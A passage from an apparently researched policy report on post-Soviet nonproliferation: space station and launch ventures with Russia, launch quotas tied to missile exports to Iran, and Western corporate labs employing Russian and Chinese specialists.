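Koptev defended the deal on commercial grounds. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia's selfish volte face* (1993), he told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, compared with $350 million from India. He added that cancelling the transfer would eliminate a possible competitor in satellite launches. His argument for restraint had little to do with the spread of missiles, so a buyer who offered more than the Americans could change the calculation.

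Much of the knowledge may already have reached India. In July Glavkosmos said that it had transferred about 80 percent of the technology and that the Indians were "ready to produce". The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* later quoted an ISRO scientist as saying in September, "We have even received drawings of the engine". Both sources had reasons to exaggerate, since Glavkosmos wanted to show that cancellation was pointless and ISRO wanted to show that India could manage alone. An American diplomatic source replied that India could not complete the engines without the remaining technology.

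In March 1994 Russia agreed to sell India four finished engines, and three more if needed, but no technology. India then started its own engine project, with a budget of about $108 million and a plan to test by the end of 1998, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. It did not put a satellite into orbit with its own cryogenic stage until January 2014, so Glavkosmos's claim that India was ready to produce the engines is hard to believe. The drawings may have helped, but they did not replace the training and equipment that Russia withheld. The delay is an imperfect measure of what the 1993 bargain achieved, because India's own research was already behind schedule and might run short of money, as Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan* noted at the time.

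In Congress, some members who had supported the station worried about Russia's economy and the hidden costs of such a complicated project. They also disliked rewarding a former enemy in a way that might cost American jobs. At the September briefing, a reporter pointed out that a large Russian share must mean a smaller American one. The official answered that fitting the two countries' hardware together might produce a net gain in jobs, but admitted that nobody yet had a clear answer. Clinton won over congressional leaders at a meeting on 29 November, where he presented the partnership as a chance to turn Cold War missiles into vehicles for supplying the station.

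### Russian hardware on the critical path

Critics in Congress had good reason to ask what would happen if Russia failed to deliver. On 2 September the White House told reporters that the Russian contribution would be "a bonus" to an American station that would go ahead anyway. Two months later NASA and the Russian Space Agency agreed on a plan that made Russian modules central to the station's first stages, so the rest of the project could not proceed without them.

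Russia would build the first module, a propulsion and control unit later called Zarya, and the United States would pay for it. Russia would pay for the second, the Service Module, which would provide living quarters, life support and steering. Russia would also supply Progress cargo ships, whose engines would raise the station's orbit when atmospheric drag lowered it.

NASA argued mainly that relying so heavily on Russia would save time and money. Adding a Russian laboratory to a finished American station would have provided more research space but would not have replaced anything the United States had to build. NASA estimated that the joint design would cost $17.4 billion to complete, compared with $19.4 billion for the American design. It expected $1.6 billion of the saving to come from finishing 15 months earlier. The crew would also grow from four to six, and both countries would be able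 to send people and supplies to the station.

GAO's *Space Station* (1994) found no net saving from Russian participation. Russia had reduced its planned contributions since NASA made its estimate. For example, NASA had expected free Soyuz capsules as lifeboats throughout the station's life, but Russia promised them only until assembly was complete. GAO calculated that Russian participation would add $0.4 billion to the station's budget and at least $1.4 billion elsewhere at NASA.

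Some of the extra cost came from the orbit. A rocket cannot fly directly into an orbit whose tilt to the equator is smaller than the latitude of its launch site, and Russia's main site, Baikonur, is at about 46 degrees north. NASA therefore changed the planned orbit's tilt from 28.8 degrees to 51.6 degrees. The shuttle, which launched from Florida, could carry 13,000 pounds less to the new orbit, so NASA had to improve the shuttle. The joint design also required two more shuttle flights for assembly.

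NASA and GAO disagreed about how to price those flights. GAO divided the shuttle's whole operating budget by the number of flights, which gave $373 million per flight. NASA counted only fuel and other expendable items, which came to about $40 million. Using NASA's figure, the extra costs outside the station's budget fall from $1.4 billion to about $0.7 billion. NASA also objected to counting the $400 million contract. Even without that contract, and with flights at NASA's price, Russian participation would have raised the total cost. NASA still hoped to save $2 billion, but mostly through cuts unrelated to Russia.

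The delays began when the Russian government failed to fund the Service Module. NASA was worried by late 1995, and the module soon fell eight months behind. In February 1997 NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, told Congress that the station's first launch, planned for that November, might be delayed. Congressional officials wanted NASA to be ready to continue without Russia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian Woes May Delay Work on Space Station*. Zarya, which the United States had financed, was in orbit by December 1998, but the Service Module did not launch until July 2000. Lack of money was a larger problem than lack of skill, since Russian industry could clearly build the hardware.

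GAO's *Space Station* (1999) reports that by 1999 NASA expected to spend about $1.2 billion protecting the station against Russian failures. About $261 million was for a temporary American control module and changes to Zarya, and about $730 million was for American systems to keep the station in orbit and supplied. NASA also sent Russia $60 million in 1998 to continue work on the Service Module and the Soyuz and Progress vehicles, and planned to pay another $100 million in 1999. In return for the first payment, Russia gave up storage space and 4,000 hours of its crew's research time on the station.

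Russia was one of several causes of the station's rising cost. NASA's estimate for development grew from $17.4 billion to between $24 billion and $26 billion by 1999. Boeing, the main American contractor, expected to exceed its budget by $986 million, and the cost of science facilities and operations had also risen by billions. But Russia's late payments meant NASA had to wait, build a replacement, or give Russia more money to finish what Russia had promised to provide at its own expense. By 1998 NASA was doing all three.

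## Giving missile factories commercial launch work

The 1993 bargain also opened the commercial launch market to Russian rockets, which brought Russian factories more money than the space station did. The American aerospace company Lockheed formed a joint venture with two Russian rocket builders that year. By July 1999 it had sent about $1.5 billion to Russia, according to testimony in the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Has the Russian Space Launch Quota Achieved Its Purpose?* (1999). That was nearly twice what NASA had paid Russia by the end of 1998, and more than five times what the ISTC had put into projects by March 2001.

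Commercial contracts could support more people than grants because satellite companies needed rockets anyway and did not depend on an aid budget. A launch contract paid a factory for a product, so the income could also cover the wages of the technicians and guards whom ISTC grants left out. But nobody checked whether those employees had knowledge that a foreign missile programme would want.

Russian organisations had struggled to sell launches by themselves. Glavkosmos, the company behind the Indian engine contract, had failed to become a launch supplier to the satellite operator Intelsat. The Office of Technology Assessment (1995) describes its officials as abrasive and inexperienced in business. In a joint venture, the Russian partner built and launched the rocket, while the Western partner found customers and dealt with export licences. This let the factory earn dollars from skills it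 already had. Most of the launchers built by Khrunichev, Energia and Ukraine's Yuzhnoye were descended from ballistic missiles, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Rockets R Us*.

### The main ventures

| Venture and starting date | Original partners | Product | Sales or launches | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed-Khrunichev-Energia, 1993 | The three companies in its name | Proton rocket | 19 launches on order in July 1999 | Last Western commercial satellite in 2019 |
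| Sea Launch, 1995 | Boeing 40%, Energia 25%, Kvaerner of Norway 20%, Yuzhnoye and Yuzhmash 15% | Zenit rocket | 36 launches | Bankruptcy in 2009; last launch in 2014 |
| Eurockot, 1995 | Daimler-Benz Aerospace 51%, Khrunichev 49% | Rockot, a converted SS-19 missile | Small satellites for low orbits | Last Rockot flight in 2019 |
| Starsem, 1996 | European companies 50%, Russian Space Agency 25%, Samara rocket factory 25% | Soyuz rocket | 24 Globalstar telephone satellites in 1999, then others | Stopped after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine |
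| Kosmotras, 1997 | Russian and Ukrainian organisations | Dnepr, a converted SS-18 missile | 22 launches | Last launch in 2015 |
| RD AMROSS, 1997 | Pratt & Whitney and Energomash | RD-180 engine | 101 engines ordered for $1 billion | Last deliveries in 2021 |

In 1992 Lockheed was looking for a way into the launch business, and it had Washington's encouragement, which the backers of the failed Makeyev venture had lacked. It acquired worldwide rights to sell Proton launches. In 1995 it merged with Martin Marietta, which sold launches on the American Atlas rocket, and the new company marketed both rockets through International Launch Services (ILS). Proton launched its first commercial satellite for a non-Russian operator, Luxembourg's SES, in April 1996 (SpaceNews, 2016).

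Wilbur Trafton, the president of ILS, told the senators that the venture gave more than 100,000 Russian engineers, scientists and technicians a regular paycheck. Its by-laws required the Russian partners to follow nonproliferation rules. Whenever the State Department named organisations for sanctions, ILS asked its partners whether they had ever dealt with them, and the partners always said no. This check was weak because it relied on the partners' word. But John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser on arms control, also knew of no improper dealings with Iran by Khrunichev or Energia.

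Khrunichev became the principal owner of ILS in 2008. Proton then lost much of its reputation for reliability. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Accident-Prone Proton Rocket to Get Even More Competitive* (2015) reports six crashes in the previous four years.

Sea Launch flew Zenit rockets from a converted oil platform at the equator. Boeing managed the $500 million project and found the customers, but most of the technology came from its partners. By October 1998, before its first flight, the venture had contracts for 18 launches. It gave work to Yuzhmash, the Ukrainian missile factory that later came under suspicion over North Korea's missile engines. Energia took control of Sea Launch after the venture went bankrupt.

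Starsem's rocket, Soyuz, was descended from the R-7, the world's first intercontinental missile, but the Samara factory was still building new Soyuz rockets. Rockot and Dnepr used missiles that the armed forces no longer needed. Rockot and Dnepr launches probably supported fewer production workers than Soyuz launches, since the factories had built the missiles years earlier, but each launch used up a missile. An executive at Thiokol, an American rocket-motor maker, calculated that surplus missiles could meet about 25 years of demand for small launchers, according to *Economics vs. Nonproliferation* (Zaborsky, 2000). American makers of small rockets complained about the competition, though a US trade official told senators in 1999 that there was little evidence of disruption so far.

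In 1996, Lockheed Martin chose the RD-180, which Energomash built near Moscow, for its new Atlas rockets. Trafton called it the best rocket engine in the world. He said the United States had developed only one large rocket engine in the previous 25 to 30 years, while Russia had developed about 45 over a longer period. An Atlas then in service needed nine engine staging events to put a satellite on course for a high orbit, and the RD-180 would reduce this to two. The Pentagon therefore gained technology from the purchase, but relying on the engine later gave Russia leverage over American launches.

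### What one launch could pay for

No published accounts show how much of this income went to wages, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Jamestown Foundation's *Washington Looks Anew to Halt Russian-Iranian Missile Cooperation* put the price of a satellite launch at $60 million to $100 million in 1998, and the RD-180 contract works out at about $9.9 million per engine. The table assumes that a quarter of each price reached Russian workers as wages. It uses the average Russian wage around 2000, which was about $4 a day, or $880 for a working year of 220 days.

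| Step | One Proton launch | One RD-180 engine |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $80 million (middle of the range) | $9.9 million |
| Wages at 25 percent (assumption) | $20 million | $2.5 million |
| Years of work at the average wage (estimate) | about 23,000 | about 2,800 |
| Years of work at twice the average wage (estimate) | about 11,000 | about 1,400 |

The last two rows show how many annual wages the money could have covered, not how many people worked on a launch or an engine. The true figures were probably lower, because skilled engineers may have earned more than twice the average and dollar wages were higher before the rouble collapsed in August 1998. But even if only a tenth of a launch's price went on wages, that would have been $8 million, as much as the salaries in 50 average ISTC projects.

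The same method can be used to check Trafton's figure of 100,000 people. Divided among them over six years, $1.5 billion comes to $2,500 per person per year, which also had to cover materials, equipment and profit. That could have paid everyone the average wage in 2000 only if about a third of the money went on wages. Many of them probably worked for suppliers and spent only part of their time on Proton. International Launch Services' *Khrunichev State Research and Production Space Center Update on Performance* puts Khrunichev's own workforce at 40,000 around 2010, after it had absorbed six other companies. Trafton also had a reason to choose a large number, since he was asking the government to stop limiting Proton sales.

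### Launch quotas and missile exports

The United States could limit Russian launches because even commercial satellites built in other countries contained American parts, so they needed an American export licence to go to a Russian launch site. The 1993 agreement allowed Russia to launch nine satellites to geostationary orbit by the end of 2000. A satellite in this orbit keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and stays above one point on the equator, which suits television and telephone services. Russian prices could be no more than 7.5 percent below those of Western companies, because American rocket makers feared that state factories with cheap labour would undercut them.

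A 1996 amendment raised the limit to 16 launches, with up to four more if demand grew, and widened the permitted price gap to 15 percent. The limit would rise automatically once the world market reached an average of 24 satellites a year. Trafton complained that the government had refused to apply the increases. Catherine Novelli, an assistant US trade representative, replied that the average was only 21, so the increases were not yet due.

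Early in 1998 the Clinton administration gave the quota a second purpose by deciding to offer Russia more launches if it stopped its companies from helping Iran's missile programme. At $60 million to $100 million each, four extra launches would be worth $240 million to $400 million. In December the administration warned that it would keep the limit at 16 unless Russia did much more. Zaborsky reports that Russian negotiators responded that if Washington wanted strict export controls, it would have to allow 25 launches by the end of 2001.

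In early July 1999 the Russian parliament passed an export control law with criminal penalties, and later that month Clinton raised the launch quota to 20. Holum argued that the quota had helped. He said that protests at the highest levels had not been enough, but that costs to space companies got the Russian Space Agency's attention. The timing supports him, but the United States had also sanctioned ten Russian organisations in 1998 and 1999, so the quota's effect is hard to isolate. Enforcing the law also proved harder than passing it. Zaborsky found that by September 2000 Russia had made little progress on its plan to end cooperation with Iran.

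Lockheed Martin objected that the quota punished companies that had done nothing wrong. Trafton wanted the government to support firms that obeyed the rules and penalise those that did not. Holum answered that this would leave other Russian companies free to help Iran. He wanted to pressure the Russian government, because only it could control the whole industry.

The quota had not blocked any contracted launch by July 1999, but it made customers nervous about future ones. ILS had made its last competitive Proton sale in October 1997, and that customer had insisted on the right to withdraw without penalty if the quota interfered. A year after the hearing, seven of the 20 permitted launches remained unused, but Satellite Today's *Delay In Proton Quotas Causes Problems* (2000) reported that uncertainty was still holding up business because a launch took two years to arrange. Trafton warned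 that the venture would not survive and that Khrunichev would turn to a French partner less concerned about missile exports. The venture survived, so he overstated the danger, but the pressure on Russia also imposed costs on an American company.

Those costs help explain why the US government let the quota on Russian launches lapse. Demand for launches had grown, Proton prices had reached market levels, and satellite companies wanted more rockets to choose from. They also had more influence than the rocket makers, since launches earned only $6.6 billion of the space industry's $69 billion in revenue in 1999. The United States lifted Ukraine's quota in June 2000, two years after agreeing to let it join the MTCR. Russia's agreement expired on 31 December 2000. International Launch Services' *U.S. Government Allows Quota on Russian Launches to Expire* welcomed the decision, saying the quota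 had "outlived its usefulness".

### Penalties for sharing technical data

Engineers must exchange technical information to fit a satellite to a rocket, so the ventures created a risk that American know-how would reach Russian and Ukrainian missile builders. In 1998 Boeing disclosed that it might have passed information to its Sea Launch partners without approval. The State Department suspended Boeing's licence for the project on 27 July and restored it on 30 September, after a settlement, according to Boeing (1998).

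The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing to Pay $10-Million Sea Launch Fine* (1998) described the penalty as the largest ever under the Arms Export Control Act. Boeing had to pay the government $7.5 million and spend the other $2.5 million on a computer system that would let officials track sensitive documents. A State Department official counted 207 violations but said none had damaged national security. According to congressional sources, Boeing had shared information with Energia and Yuzhnoye without a State Department representative present. A criminal investigation was still open when the company settled.

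In 2003 Hughes Electronics and Boeing Satellite Systems, a former Hughes business, agreed to pay a larger penalty, $32 million, over technology transfers that followed failed launches of Chinese rockets in 1995 and 1996. Satellite Today's *Export Missteps Spur Reforms* (2003) reported that each company would also appoint an outside compliance officer. Investigating a failed launch is especially risky because advice on why a rocket failed can also help its builders make better missiles.

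### Keeping the missile industry alive

Critics of the space station payments had objected to supporting the industry behind the Soviet threat. The same objection applied to launch income, and it led to a practical dispute over the RD-180 contract. Lockheed Martin wanted to advance Energomash $25 million for machine tools so the plant could make 19 engines a year instead of nine. It applied for a licence in July 1998 and was still waiting a year later. The State Department told the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee that the original licence prohibited improvements to the production line, and that the department had to regulate the financing of "foreign military infrastructure". The department also barred the Moscow Aviation Institute from supplying any of the equipment.

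Specialists on Russia and security raised similar worries at a workshop that Logsdon and Millar organised in December 2000. One participant feared that engineers would continue their military work and improve it with what they learned from civilian projects. Another saw "a very real risk of propping up the military". Participants also noted that the defence ministry and the space agency were jointly funding satellites for both civilian and military use, which made it hard to support one side without helping the other.

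Others at the workshop thought a collapse would be more dangerous. They argued that Russia would still have its nuclear missiles but might be unable to maintain the systems around them, which could lead to an accidental or mistaken launch. One pointed to Russia's disintegrating early warning system and said the United States should fear Russia's weakness more than its strength.

This reply is persuasive about the danger of collapse but less persuasive about the remedy. A Proton contract paid Khrunichev and its suppliers, so any benefit to the crews of early warning radars would have been indirect. The case for keeping specialists employed is stronger. Walter Slocombe, the Pentagon's policy chief, told the senators that legitimate work gave Russian companies an alternative to helping Iran, and that American business gave them something to lose if they helped it. But he did not accept that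 keeping the quota would drive specialists who were already employed to other work.

The argument for tolerating some military benefit also depended on Russia's weakness at the time. The workshop participant who feared that weakness accepted that the military benefits might become "a much more serious issue" later. By around 2010, commercial Proton sales had helped the state-owned company Khrunichev take over struggling suppliers, and its control of Proton's supply chain and manufacturing had grown from 30 percent to more than 65 percent.

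## Hiring a rival's researchers into foreign corporate laboratories

A launch venture could employ only people who built rockets, but companies that wanted software, processors or aircraft parts could use other Russian specialists. From the early 1990s, Sun Microsystems, Boeing and Intel hired such specialists and let them work where they lived. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and several of its former researchers now run Chinese AI companies.

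### Sun and the Elbrus designers

Boris Babayan led the development of the Elbrus supercomputers, which the Soviet missile defence system and the space mission control centre depended on, according to The History of Computing Project. The Computer History Museum's *Babayan, Boris oral history* (2012) records that state funding for his team stopped in 1991. Sun, a Californian computer maker, had contacted the team in 1990, and by March 1992 Babayan and 50 colleagues were spending much of their time adapting its SPARC processor design for supercomputers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Microsystems Taps Russians for Computing Talent* (1992).

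Sun wanted Soviet designers because their slow chips had forced them to learn how to make many processors work together and write software that wasted as little computing power as possible. David Ditzel, Sun's director of advanced systems, admitted that the company could not have afforded such a team at Western salaries. He said Sun paid enough to keep the team together, but not far above local standards. Tech Monitor reported that the pay was about what the team had earned before the Soviet collapse.

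*Sun Expands Alliance With Russian Computer Scientists* (Halfhill, November 1992) described a closer arrangement, in which Sun had put 33 leading computer scientists, including Babayan, on exclusive contracts in Moscow, St Petersburg and Novosibirsk. They would spend 12 to 18 months working on compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's code into instructions a processor can run. American export rules stopped Sun from giving them anything more powerful than a SPARCstation 1+, one of its desktop workstations, and unless the rules changed, the Russians would not be allowed to buy the software they were helping to write.

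Sun also took a 10 percent stake in Elvis+, a company of 53 scientists that a leading Soviet satellite designer had founded to work on wireless networks, according to Tech Monitor's *Let me be your teddy bear*.

Babayan's team stayed together for many years after its first contracts ended. In 2004 Intel hired about 600 engineers from his Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies and its subsidiary Unipro, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). Intel also acquired licensing rights to the two firms' patents, and Babayan said salaries would rise significantly. The centre had meanwhile developed its own Elbrus processor, so foreign contracts had probably helped preserve a Russian chip design team as well as its members' incomes.

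### Boeing in Moscow

Boeing set up a research centre in Moscow in 1993 and added a design centre in 1998. By then it had 40 contracts with Russian institutes and companies, which kept about 300 leading engineers and scientists in work, according to Boeing (1998). In the design centre's first project, engineers from Ilyushin, a Russian aircraft maker, redesigned the arches for the centre luggage bins of the Boeing 777. Boeing had been assembling the arches from layers of sheet metal and machined parts. The new design was cheaper because it made most of each arch from a single piece of aluminium. The Ilyushin engineers did the preliminary work with Boeing staff in Seattle.

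The operation grew quickly, from more than 650 engineers, scientists and programmers under contract, mostly from Ilyushin (Boeing 2001), to over 1,250 engineers at the design centre alone (Boeing 2010). The work also became more important. The Moscow centre designed about a third of the 787's complex nose section, according to ShowObserver's *Russia is a vital partner in the program Boeing 787*.

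Sergei Kravchenko, the head of Boeing in Russia, had been a researcher at the Academy of Sciences. In The Moscow Times' *Q&A*, he recalled that half of his old laboratory had emigrated, while others had become bank programmers or taxi drivers. He said Boeing gave contracts to Russian institutes and engineering companies, which employed the staff and paid Russian taxes. He said it had never given grants or paid scientists individually. The ISTC had avoided paying through institutes, but Boeing could do so with less risk because it was buying designs and could stop paying if they didn't arrive.

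Few of these people could have helped anyone build a bomb, because most designed aircraft. However, CFTS's *Boeing opens Kiev representative office independent of Moscow* lists engineers from Khrunichev, which built the Proton rocket, among those who worked on Boeing's orders. Boeing's centre therefore did much less to prevent weapons leakage than you would expect from its headcount.

### Intel inside a closed city

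Intel's smallest Russian laboratory employed the people who mattered most, former weapons scientists. According to NTI, an American nonprofit that works on nuclear security, Intel started a software operation in 1993 in Sarov, the former Arzamas-16. Intel appears to be the unnamed American computer company that GAO described in 2001. A Russian-speaking employee of that company had suggested hiring in the nuclear cities, and the scientists' mathematical skills and low salaries appealed to it. Over seven years, the number of former weapons scientists under contract grew from fewer than ten to about 100. They had left the weapons institute and worked full time on software for up to three times their old pay, although the institute still owned part of the operation.

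The US government was paying for similar work in the same city. Its Nuclear Cities Initiative had spent about $1.2 million on the Sarov Open Computing Center by the end of 2000. The initiative claimed to have created work for about 370 people in the nuclear cities, about 40 percent of them (roughly 150) at the centre. But the centre's director told GAO that its part-time staff were still doing weapons work at the institute and drawing salaries there. The centre had thus given them second jobs rather than moving them out of weapons work, as an unsubsidised company had done for about 100 people.

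The comparison favors Intel because it could choose the best programmers and had no duty to help anyone else. Its 100 recruits were also a tiny share of the weapons institute's staff. GAO described a firm that resembled Intel. Other technology companies had told that firm they were interested in the closed cities, but none had committed. Visitors to the cities had to apply for permission at least 45 days ahead and might still be refused.

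Intel eventually moved to a new business park that developers had built outside Sarov's fence to avoid this problem. The new centre had 190 employees and cost about $15 million, according to Evertiq's *Intel moves development unit in Russia*. Intel later decided to close it and concentrate its work in Nizhny Novgorod. East-West Digital News' *Sarov technopark* attributes the decision to high costs for a small staff and, again, difficult access for foreigners. The weapons institute was an obvious alternative employer for anyone who didn't want to move.

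### What a company job adds to a grant

Company jobs could last longer than grants. Schweitzer writes that many grant projects ended when the initial funding ran out, because the research was too basic to interest a paying customer. By contrast, Babayan was still working for Intel in 2012, more than twenty years after his state funding stopped. A full-time job also leaves less time for weapons work or a second client than a part-time grant does.

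Daily work with foreign colleagues creates stronger ties than occasional visits by ISTC collaborators. Ditzel once tried to telephone Babayan about 50 times in one day without getting through, so the two teams relied on e-mail. Boeing expected its Russian staff to speak English and travel to Seattle. It also brought some Russians back from careers in the United States, Canada and Australia.

These working ties also pass on skills. In 1998 Boeing advertised that its contracts gave Russian specialists access to its "equipment, processes, and people". Kravchenko compared scientists to musicians, who lose their ability without an instrument to practise on. He also said that Boeing's engineers developed new knowledge that they could use in Russian programmes. He was making the case for Boeing to a Russian audience, but an official worried about dual-use technology would take the same argument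 as a warning. Boeing was also advising on the Superjet 100, a Russian passenger aircraft made by Sukhoi, which also builds fighters.

In exchange, the company usually controls the results. Schweitzer argues that work for a foreign firm should count as brain drain if the firm claims the intellectual property and does not publish the results, even if the researcher never emigrates. Kravchenko's critics in Moscow complained similarly of "internal emigration", and some suspected Boeing of running a spy centre.

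Company ownership helps a sponsor trying to prevent leakage, because a firm has a commercial reason to keep its designs away from other buyers. But the host country may see that ownership as a loss, and the laboratory can't operate without the country's consent. Boeing responded by emphasising the jobs, taxes and training its centre brought to Russia. These benefits made the centre acceptable to the Russian government, but they also made it more likely to strengthen Russian industry.

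### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

When Microsoft founded what is now Microsoft Research Asia, it was building a research staff in a country whose computer industry was growing, not rescuing an existing group of weapons scientists. The laboratory still works on AI, among other subjects, and has since added sites in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore, according to Microsoft Research Asia's *About us*.

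WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026) traced the careers of 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, using a list that the news magazine The Wire China had published in February 2025. Sixteen had worked at Microsoft, more than at any other employer, most of them at its Beijing laboratory. The table shows some of the posts they later held.

| Former Microsoft employee | Later position |
|---|---|
| Jiang Daxin | Founder and chief executive of StepFun, which develops AI models |
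| Kai-Fu Lee | Chief executive of 01.AI |
| Xu Li | Chief executive of SenseTime, a computer vision company |
| Yin Qi | Chief executive of Megvii, also in computer vision; chairman of StepFun since January 2026 |
| Yu Kai | Founder and chief executive of Horizon Robotics |
| Zhou Jingren | Chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud |
| Wang Jingdong | Chief scientist for computer vision at Baidu |
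| Tian Qi | Chief AI scientist at Huawei |
| Wang Zhongyuan | President of the Beijing Academy of AI, a state laboratory |

SenseTime and Megvii are on American restriction lists because of their surveillance work. The Commerce Department added the Beijing Academy of AI to its own list in March 2025. Some former Microsoft employees therefore now run organisations that the United States is trying to stop from obtaining technology.

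This does not prove that Microsoft created their expertise. The count includes anyone who had worked for the company, whether or not they learned much there, and a prestigious laboratory tends to hire people who would have succeeded anyway. Nobody has compared its recruits with similar scientists whom it narrowly turned down, as Ganguli did for the Soros grants. China also had other sources of AI expertise. The model developer Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is not known to have spent time at a Western laboratory, according to Tech Buzz China. But DeepSeek does have former Microsoft researchers among its senior leaders, as The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China but AI boom helps it keep a window* reports.

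Microsoft defends the laboratory by saying that it has produced new technology for the company and for science in general. The best-known example is the residual network, which four of the laboratory's researchers published in 2015. It lets data skip some layers of a neural network, so engineers can train networks with many more layers. Researchers everywhere adopted the idea, including those at Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft could use the work it had paid for, but it could hardly keep the benefits to itself after publication.

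Microsoft also employed its researchers for a long time before any Chinese competitor did. Jiang Daxin worked there for more than 16 years before he co-founded StepFun in 2023, according to The Wire China's *China's AI Industry*. A full account of the laboratory has to include both those years and his later career.

### Telling retention from training

A laboratory retains expertise when it gives people who already have a dangerous skill a reason not to take it elsewhere. It builds expertise when people leave with more of that skill than they would have gained without the job. In principle, the difference for each person is:

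expertise added = (skill on leaving − skill on joining) − skill the person would have gained anyway

A sponsor should count only the skill a researcher gains in the field that worries it. A bomb designer who learns accounting, for example, does not become more dangerous. Nobody can measure the gain precisely, but a sponsor can usually tell whether it is close to zero. The sponsor should then weigh any gain against the years in which the person was not working for a rival.

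Intel's recruits at Sarov already had their weapons knowledge when they joined. Their new work was commercial software, and Schweitzer expected former weapons scientists to become rustier over time. Their skill in bomb design therefore probably declined, or at least grew more slowly than it would have at the institute. However, weapons designers also depend on computer simulation, so a programmer who returned to the institute might have brought back useful techniques. Still, the hiring was mainly retention, and it also took people out of weapons work. It is much less certain that any of them would have sold secrets without Intel's offer.

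Microsoft's Beijing laboratory worked on AI, the field of concern itself. WireScreen describes the laboratory as having trained a generation of Chinese computer scientists, and some left able to direct research at Microsoft's competitors. Chinese universities would have taught them part of this, so the laboratory added less to their expertise than their later success suggests. But years in a leading industrial laboratory must have taught them something. The laboratory mainly built expertise, though it also delayed competitors' use of it. This was not a failure by the standards of 1998, when Microsoft wanted good research and was not trying to hold back Chinese AI.

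A laboratory can also change from one type to the other. Boeing began in Moscow by employing experienced designers whose institutes had run out of money. By 2011 it employed more than 2,000 people, and Kravchenko was recruiting specialists half his age, who had been children when the Soviet Union collapsed. They had no Soviet expertise to retain, so what they learned at Boeing was new. The Energy Department's grants had also drifted towards younger people.

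### When the governments fell out

Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended the Western laboratories in Russia within about two years. Boeing suspended its Moscow design centre, which had more than 1,000 engineers, in March 2022, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Suspends Moscow Engineering Center and Halts Support to Russian Airlines*. By December a Boeing vice president described the centre as "gone". The Columbian's *Ditching Russia, Boeing pursues talent in India, Brazil, Poland, Ukraine* reports that the company had helped about 100 engineers and their families to leave Russia and had moved the work to other countries, including new centres in Poland and Brazil.

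Intel had 1,200 employees in Russia when it suspended business there in April 2022. It had 788 at the start of 2023 and only one in 2024, the director of both its Russian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Russia reports zero revenue in 2023*. Intel also sold its research building in Nizhny Novgorod, according to Mind.ua's *Intel sells its largest centre in Russia, condemning the war*.

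Boeing's relocation offer moved only about a tenth of its Russia-based engineers out of the country. Most of the others presumably stayed, with years of training in Western aircraft design. Boeing had stopped supplying parts to Russian airlines, so Russian industry had a new reason to hire them. Grants run out project by project, but a company can let a laboratory's whole staff go within months, and it is most likely to do so when relations are at their worst.

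The retreat from China has been slower. American export controls on chips and AI models have limited the technology that Microsoft's engineers there can use, much as earlier controls limited the computers that Sun could give Babayan. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told American lawmakers in 2023 that the company did no research in China on quantum computing or other sensitive technologies. The Standard reports that Microsoft considered closing the Beijing laboratory but chose to move some of its top people instead.

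In June 2023, TechNode's *Microsoft to move top AI experts from China to lab in Canada* cited a Financial Times report that Microsoft's Beijing laboratory was applying for visas to send researchers to a new site in Vancouver. The Logic's *Microsoft plans to relocate AI researchers from Beijing to Vancouver* said up to 40 people might go. Microsoft disputed the report and said it would staff the site from its laboratories around the world.

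Other American companies had made smaller commitments. Google announced an AI centre in Beijing in December 2017, and Amazon opened a laboratory in Shanghai the following year. Neither lasted nearly as long as Microsoft's, and Amazon closed its laboratory in July 2025.

Since January 2025 the US Treasury has also banned some American investments in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI, and required investors to report others. Companies on the Commerce Department's list need a licence to receive American technology. In June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to a separate list of companies it links to the Chinese military. These rules restrict money and equipment, but former Microsoft researchers keep the knowledge they already have. When WireScreen published its account in August 2026, the United States had not sanctioned any of the individuals on WireScreen's list.

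Microsoft has since offered jobs in the United States and three other countries to 1,000 top engineers in China, many more than the 40 people in the Vancouver report, but it struggled to persuade them to leave. According to TrendForce, later cuts to its Chinese cloud business were expected to affect 200 to 400 employees but spared the AI teams in Shanghai and Suzhou. Russian weapons scientists who turned down much higher pay abroad showed a similar reluctance to move, which helped the West. In China, however, this reluctance works against American efforts to limit the spread of AI expertise, because an engineer who refuses to move and then loses a job at Microsoft can join a Chinese competitor in the same city.

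## Tying space payments to Russian conduct toward Iran

In March 2000 Congress added the written condition that the 1993 space agreements had lacked. The Iran Nonproliferation Act barred most new space station payments to Russia unless the president certified that Russia was working to keep weapons technology from Iran. Neither Bill Clinton nor George W. Bush made that certification. In 2005 Congress began exempting NASA's payments because American astronauts could not live on the station without Russian spacecraft.

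### What Iran reportedly received

Reports that Russian organisations were helping Iran build missiles surfaced in 1996. *The Iran Nonproliferation Act and the International Space Station* (Squassoni and Smith, 2005), a briefing for Congress, lists the kinds of help reported: training, testing and laser equipment, materials, machine tools, maintenance manuals, and technology for guidance, engines and fuel. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia*, a register of press reports, names many of the suppliers.

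| Help | Reported supplier | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Central Aerohydrodynamic Institute and the state arms exporter | 1996 contract for a wind tunnel, model missiles and software |
| Materials | Inor, a research and production centre | Deals in 1996 for special steel and a graphite-tungsten material; in 1997 for 240 kg of steel alloy, and foil to shield guidance equipment |
| Guidance and engines | Two institutes, an engine company and a Moscow technical university | Work in 1997 on the Shahab-3 and Shahab-4 missiles |
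| Designs | Unknown | Technology from the Soviet SS-4 missile, including production instructions, in the mid-1990s |
| Training | Baltic State Technical University; the Federal Security Service (FSB) | A missile training centre in Iran, and recruitment of experts to teach there, in 1998 |

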